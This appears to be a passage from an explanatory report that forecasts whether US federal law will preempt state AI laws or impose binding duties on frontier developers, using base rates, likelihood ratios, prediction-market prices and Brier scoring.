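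Federal pressure on state AI laws continued in July, when the Federal Trade Commission sought public comment on a draft policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under the draft, federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado's law was no longer law by then (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

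These efforts are narrower than preemption by Congress. An equal protection ruling would strike down one state's law, or part of it, without creating a national standard. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission would produce a court ruling before Congress writes a statute.

#### Access to advanced models

The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI models concerns companies instead of states. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The framework includes no request to Congress, so it is not a legislative framework and does not belong in the case lists. The White House finalized it in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration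 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still refusing to describe it.

Even without a published text, officials affected what companies released. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, a power Congress had granted long before, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

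More may follow in the same way. By November 6, the Justice Department had created another task force to coordinate its AI misuse cases and work with the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Two questions, two forecasts

"Will federal action stop a state from enforcing an AI law?" can resolve yes in more ways than "Will a federal statute preempt state AI laws?", so a forecaster answering the first question has to include the chance of executive action. Suppose the chance of a statute is 10 percent and the chance of effective executive action is 40 percent. The chance of at least one is 46 percent if the two are independent, and 50 percent if success by one route would always make the other unnecessary, so that only one ever happens.

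The two routes, legislation and agency action, probably affect each other. Trump signed the December 2025 order days after negotiators left preemption out of the defense bill, which suggests that the White House turns to agencies when Congress refuses. If agencies give the administration much of what it wants, it has less reason to bargain for a law, but a few defeats in court would give it more.

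For a question about statutes, the 10 percent estimate stays the same however many orders, lawsuits and agency statements come out. This is hard to stick to when following the news, because a headline about Washington overriding state AI laws may refer to any of these.

A forecasting question about executive policy should name the state law or the kind of company conduct that has to change, because whoever judges the question can't check the text of a voluntary, unpublished framework. It also needs an end date, because a new president can revoke an order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025.

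## A worked forecast for federal AI legislation

As of December 5, 2026, there is about a 1 percent chance that the current Congress overrides state laws on AI development before it ends on January 3, 2027. There is about a 12 percent chance that a federal law overrides them by the end of 2028, and about a 13 percent chance that a federal law puts binding duties on the developers of the most advanced models by the end of 2027. The last two figures rest partly on judgment and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

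### The three questions

1. **Preemption in this Congress.** Yes, if a bill becomes law by January 3, 2027 and its text bars states from enforcing their own laws on how companies develop AI models for at least one year. Rules on safety testing, risk disclosure and incident reporting all count as laws on AI development.
2. **Preemption by the end of 2028.** The same test, with a deadline of December 31, 2028.
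3. **Binding duties by the end of 2027.** Yes, if a bill becomes law by December 31, 2027 that requires developers of the most advanced models to do something, such as test, report or undergo audits, and penalizes them if they don't.

Executive orders, court rulings and conditions on federal grants do not count for any of the three. A law that overrides only conflicting state rules does not count as preemption.

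The June 2026 draft would have met the second question's test but failed the stricter test, which requires two of four subjects. If Congress instead passed the FRONTIER Act and left stricter state laws in force, as Lori Trahan's November summary proposes, the third question would resolve Yes and the second No.

### What the November election changed

Democrats flipped nine Senate seats and will hold a 56 to 44 majority (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*). In the House they have 260 seats to the Republicans' 173, their largest majority in more than 30 years (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two House seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

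The table shows how many votes each side would need from the other in 2027 if every member voted and each party stayed united. It leaves out the two Louisiana seats.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed for a Democratic bill | Democrats needed for Trump's version of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 45 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 | Not applicable |
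| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | Not applicable |

Trump's version would override state laws and replace them with only light federal rules. Until January, Republicans need seven Democratic senators to pass it. After that, they will need 16, plus 45 House Democrats, and Democratic leaders will decide whether it gets a vote.

The Constitution also makes it difficult for Congress to ban state AI laws without setting federal rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a Supreme Court ruling that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors there. Congress has usually replaced the state laws it preempted with a federal rule. From January, Democrats will have the main say over what a federal AI rule requires.

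A Democratic bill needs the votes of only four Republican senators, but it also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter *Transformer* the day after the election, Hashim (2026) argues that both have become easier to get. Republicans who blame Trump for their losses may break with him, and candidates backed by the AI industry's political committees did badly. Trump, who hates losing, may also turn on the advisers who opposed regulation.

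The election also removed one obstacle. In June, House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a legislative win before the midterms, according to Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Fewer than 0.5 percent of voters, though, named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote, according to a New York Times/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

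### Pooling the cases into a base rate

The comparison group for the preemption request is the 77 requests in the two case lists and the other 18 in the AI framework. Congress enacted at least part of 21 of those 95 requests, or 22 percent, during the Congress that first received them. That rate covers the whole period from publication to the end of a Congress, which doesn't match the period in either preemption question, so two other counts from the same lists fit better.

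| Window | Requests | Enacted at least in part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Congress, from publication to its end | 95 | 21 | 22% |
| The next Congress, for requests left over from the first | 48 | 9 | 19% |
| After December 5 of a Congress's second year, for requests still pending | 106 | 3 | 3% |

The second row leaves out Trump's pending crypto and health requests because the next Congress has not met. The nine successes were four telecommunications requests, three cybersecurity requests, electronic signatures and portable health insurance. The third row counts a request once for each Congress in which it was still open at the start of December of the second year. Its three successes all came from cybersecurity laws signed in December 2014.

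A count of 9 in 48 does not show that the true rate is 19 percent, because a true rate of 15 or 25 percent could easily produce the same count. The beta distribution is a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is, from 0 to 100 percent, given the cases so far. Two numbers set its shape:

> successes + 1 = 10
> failures + 1 = 40

The extra success and extra failure make every rate equally plausible before any data are counted. The curve's average is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent, and its middle 90 percent runs from about 12 to 30 percent. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 10, 40) and BETA.INV(0.95, 10, 40) give the two ends of that range.

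This interval is too narrow because the 48 requests came from only 11 proposals and are not independent. Treating the requests as 11 independent cases with about the same success rate (2 successes and 9 failures) gives an average of 23 percent and an interval from 7 to 44 percent. The forecast for the second question starts from 20 percent and uses this wider interval.

### Question 1: preemption by January 3, 2027

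The count of 3 in 106 gives a beta average of 3.7 percent, with an interval from about 1 to 7 percent. A different method gives a similar answer. The framework came out 289 days before the end of the Congress, and 29 of those days remain. If the 22 percent chance for the whole window were spread evenly over it, the chance for the remaining days would be:

> 1 − (1 − 0.22)^(29 ÷ 289) ≈ 2.5 percent

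The evidence that preemption will pass is weaker than for the average pending request. Negotiators left it out of last year's defense act, and Democratic senators, whose votes Republicans still need, can expect better terms if they wait four weeks. A likelihood ratio of 0.3 seems fair, though nobody has measured one for this situation.

> 3.7 percent = odds of 0.038
> 0.038 × 0.3 = 0.0115, or about 1.1 percent

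Multiplying the chances of each stage is a useful check on the forecast. Suppose there is a 2.5 percent chance that negotiators put preemption into the defense act or another year-end bill. If they do, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that both chambers pass the bill with the clause still in it, a 70 percent chance that the clause meets the forecasting question's criteria, and a 95 percent chance that Trump signs the bill by January 3. The chance that all four happen is then about 1.3 percent.

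The text of the defense bill could resolve most of the uncertainty in this forecast within days. If it has no preemption clause, the forecast should drop to a few tenths of a percent.

### Question 2: preemption by the end of 2028

A starting rate of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratios below are estimates except where the table says otherwise.

| Evidence | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
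| Divided government in 2027 and 2028 | 1.0 | Already in the base rate |
| The request would override state law | 1.0 | Congress enacted 1 of 5 comparable leftover requests |
| Two defeats in 2025, with opposition from Republican governors | 0.6 | Judgment |
| A bill with sponsors from both parties already exists | 1.5 | Judgment |
| The new majority wants federal duties and opposes a bare ban | 0.5 | Judgment |

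The first ratio is 1.0 because all 11 proposals in the base rate faced divided government in the next Congress. Lowering the odds for the Democratic victory in general would therefore count it twice. The last ratio covers only the new majority's dislike of this particular request.

The second ratio is based on five requests that were mainly about overriding state law, excluding the Telecommunications Act. Congress enacted the one on electronic signatures but not the four on data breaches, privacy and the location of data centers. One in five matches the base rate, though five cases are too few to prove much.

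Multiplying the ratios gives 0.45, and 0.25 × 0.45 gives odds of 0.11, or about 10 percent. The base rate covers only the next Congress, so adding the 1 percent from the first question brings the total to 11 percent.

The stage-by-stage check has to include more than one way for preemption to become law:

- The most likely route is a Democratic bill that puts duties on developers and overrides state laws as the price of Republican votes. The method used for the third question gives a 26 percent chance that Congress enacts such duties by the end of 2028. If 40 percent of those laws would include a qualifying ban on state rules, this route adds 10 percent.
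- A preemption law without duties on developers, perhaps traded for children's online safety rules, adds about 2 percent.
- The remaining weeks of the current Congress add 1 percent.

The total is 13 percent. Splitting the difference with the first method gives 12 percent.

The 40 percent is the weakest number in the calculation. It could be higher, because Republicans and AI companies would want preemption in return for accepting new duties, or lower, because Trahan's November summary would let stricter state laws stand. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) also separates a federal standard from preemption, predicting that the midterms could bring a standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

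### Question 3: binding duties by the end of 2027

The case lists are a poor guide to the third question because binding duties would come mainly from Democrats. Edwards and colleagues' study of important bills provides a better base rate. Under divided government, 6 percent of the bills the president opposed became law, compared with 47 percent of those the president supported.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that he opposes the Democrats' bill to the end, and a 25 percent chance that he accepts some version of it:

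> (0.75 × 6 percent) + (0.25 × 47 percent) = 16 percent

That rate covers a full two-year Congress, but the question covers only the first year, so halving it to 8 percent is reasonable. Although Congress passes most of its laws in the second year, a new majority schedules its priorities early, and the annual defense act usually becomes law in December, just before the deadline.

Three pieces of evidence then change the odds, again by judgment:

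- **Existing text and sponsors from both parties (1.5).** Committees can start from the FRONTIER Act in January.
- **Public pressure (1.5).** Most voters want new government rules for AI, according to a Reuters poll reported in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).
- **Disagreement among Democrats (0.8).** Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe at least three camps. Progressives want moratoriums and taxes, while others would start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have, or with independent audits. One party insider told them, "There is no plan."

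The three ratios multiply to 1.8. Odds of 0.088 become 0.159, or about 14 percent.

#### Checking the stages

Each chance in the table assumes that the bill has already passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| House passes a bill with binding duties | 70% | Democrats need no Republican votes but have to agree on a text |
| 60 senators vote to end debate | 40% | Needs all 56 Democrats and four Republicans |
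| Both chambers pass the same text by December 2027 | 70% | One party controls both chambers |
| Trump signs it or lets it become law | 45% | At least four Republican senators would already support it |

The product is 8.8 percent. The duties could also become law in two other ways. Congress might override a veto, which adds about 1 percentage point if an override has a one in ten chance. Democrats might also attach the duties to a bill that has to pass, a tactic that Ed Mills of the investment firm Raymond James raises in the AsiaOne article. That adds about 3 points. The total is about 13 percent, close to the first method's answer.

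The two methods' agreement is weak confirmation because both rely on the same judgments about Trump and the Democrats. The stages are more useful for showing which news should change the forecast.

| News | New forecast for question 3 |
|---|---|
| Four Republican senators commit to a bill | 23% |
| Trump says he would sign one | 21% |
| Both | 40% |
| Trump makes a firm veto threat | 7% |

Hearings and new bills should barely change the forecast. It already assumes both because, according to the AsiaOne article, Democrats plan many bills and want industry leaders to testify.

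### How published predictions compare

Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. It would set strict safety rules, make developers test their strongest models and get approval for them, and override fewer state laws. Hashim discusses Trump's signature separately, so "pass" may mean only that Congress passes the bill. The forecast doesn't include a probability.

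Even on that reading, the timing looks too early. The stages above give a 20 percent chance that any standalone bill with binding duties reaches Trump by the end of 2027, and a much lower chance by spring. The fastest success in the two case lists, the stablecoin law, took four months from the president's request, and senators had already introduced that bill. The family leave law of 1993 took only weeks, but Congress had already passed it twice. Five months before the election, Hashim expected the bipartisan draft to go nowhere. Hashim's forecast then moved in the right direction, but probably too far, because after the election Trump could still veto a bill and passing one still required Republican votes.

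Others are more cautious. The AsiaOne article says that any AI legislation faces "steep odds" while Trump is president, though Mills thinks the probability is "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could overcome Trump's opposition. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but expected slow progress. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity for light regulation. A light law could still resolve the third question as Yes if it required incident reports and punished companies that failed to file them.

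LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* said that a broad preemption deal would most likely not happen and that a moratorium in the defense bill seemed "unlikely to succeed". The attempt to put a moratorium in the defense bill did fail.

#### Market prices

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 24 cents corresponds to about a 24 percent chance. Several markets have covered federal AI law, but the prices below all date from before the election.

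| Market | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* | Any AI-specific preemption, including penalties for states | 38% in November 2025, 24% in March 2026 |
| Kalshi contract, in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* | A law restricting products that use large language models, by January 1, 2027 | 32% in March 2026 |
| The same contract, in ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* | The same | 17% in early June 2026 |

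Forecasters need to adjust an old market price for time before comparing it with a new estimate. Manifold's 24 percent was for a period of about nine and a half months. If that probability is spread evenly over the period, slightly under 3 percent falls in the last 29 days. Kalshi's 17 percent was for 212 days, and the same calculation gives about 2 percent for the last 27. Both results are close to the 1 percent forecast here for preemption in this Congress, especially since Manifold's question is easier to satisfy.

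The Kalshi contract differs from the third question. To count under its rules, a law must ban products that use large language models, limit how companies train them, prevent some uses, or restrict trade in them, so a duty to test models and report incidents might not count. The bill must also be listed as law on Congress.gov. In 2025 a similar contract traded at one cent, and Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* stated that the Take It Down Act did not count.

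Thin trading is another reason for caution. Only $31 had changed hands on the Kalshi contract in the day before the June price, and Manifold uses play money.

A Manifold question that runs to November 2028 is the closest match to the second question here. It asks whether a federal statute will override SB 53, California's 2025 law that makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Executive orders and grant conditions don't count, and the question resolves No if California repeals or materially alters the law first. Its probability should therefore be slightly lower than the probability that a federal statute preempts any state's law.

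### Scoring the forecasts

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the federal government would enact substantive AI regulation before January 1, 2026. The final crowd forecast was 1 percent, and the government enacted none. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so the crowd scored (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001, close to the perfect score of 0.

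That score is weak evidence of skill, because No was the safe guess. The table shows how four forecasts on the third question would score. The last column gives each forecast's expected score if the true chance is 13 percent.

| Forecast | Score if no law passes | Score if a law passes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.960 | 0.125 |
| 13% | 0.017 | 0.757 | 0.113 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
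| 70% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.438 |

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the true chance, which encourages honest forecasts. But the difference in expected score between forecasts of 2 and 13 percent is small. If the true chance on every question were 13 percent, it would take about 150 questions to show reliably that the 13 percent forecaster was better. It would take only a few to show that someone who always said 70 percent was forecasting badly.

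One outcome therefore can't show whether a forecast of 13 percent was right. A forecaster should record each probability with its date and reasons, then score dozens of forecasts together and compare the result with the score from using the base rate alone.

### How much the reference class matters

The next table applies the same likelihood ratios to different starting rates. Its results for question 2 exclude the 1 percent from the current Congress.

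| Question | Reference class | Starting rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leftover requests in the next Congress | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | The same, technology only (8 of 27) | 31% | 17% |
| 2 | The same, without the loosely fitting Clinton proposals (4 of 42) | 11% | 5% |
| 2 | Trump's and Biden's State of the Union requests | 21% | 11% |
| 2 | Formal proposals, 1949–2010 | 44% | 26% |
| 2 | All bills | 2% | 1% |
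| 3 | Important bills, weighted by Trump's likely position | 16% | 14% |
| 3 | Important bills that the president opposed | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | Majority-party priorities that got most of what the party wanted | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | Majority-party priorities that got at least some of it | 51% | 38% |
| 3 | All bills | 2% | 2% |

The second question's forecast ranges from 5 to 17 percent without the two extremes (all bills and formal proposals). The interval on the base rate implies a wider range, from 3 to 26 percent.

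The forecast for the third question depends mostly on whether Trump opposes the bill to the end. It rises to 22 percent if there is a 50 percent chance that he does, and falls to 9 percent if that chance is 90 percent. The 51 percent figure for majority priorities also includes victories that might be too small to count as a binding duty on developers.

Two people who disagree about how likely a federal AI law is should compare their starting rates and their views on Trump before arguing over the latest news, because these can change the forecast by more than any of the smaller ratios.

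### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Forecasting an easier event than the question describes | The estimate stays the same when "Congress passes" replaces "becomes law" |
| Starting from votes instead of requests | The starting rate for a new proposal is above 60 percent |
| Counting the same evidence twice | Several ratios in a row have the same underlying cause, such as a committee's approval and its chair's support |
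| Ignoring the deadline | The forecast has barely changed since the spring although most of the window has passed |
| Treating related requests as independent | The interval is narrow although most successes come from a few documents |
| Leaving out routes to passage | Multiplied stages give a chance far below the base rate, and none of them includes a larger bill |
| Using overall chances where later stages need conditional ones | The chance of 60 Senate votes is the same whether or not the House has passed the bill |
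| Overreacting to one event | A forecast more than triples overnight although the votes needed and the president's position are the same |
| Confusing agency action with law | A lawsuit or executive order raises the chance of a statute |
| Giving inconsistent answers | The chance of preemption by 2027 is higher than the chance by 2028 |
| Copying a market price | The forecaster cannot say which laws would make the contract pay out, or how much money has traded |
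| Claiming success after one result | The forecaster cites a correct call without its probability |

Checking the answers for consistency takes only a minute. Every law that would resolve the first question as Yes would also resolve the second as Yes, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. The same test works on a single question with several deadlines, since each later date must have an equal or higher probability.
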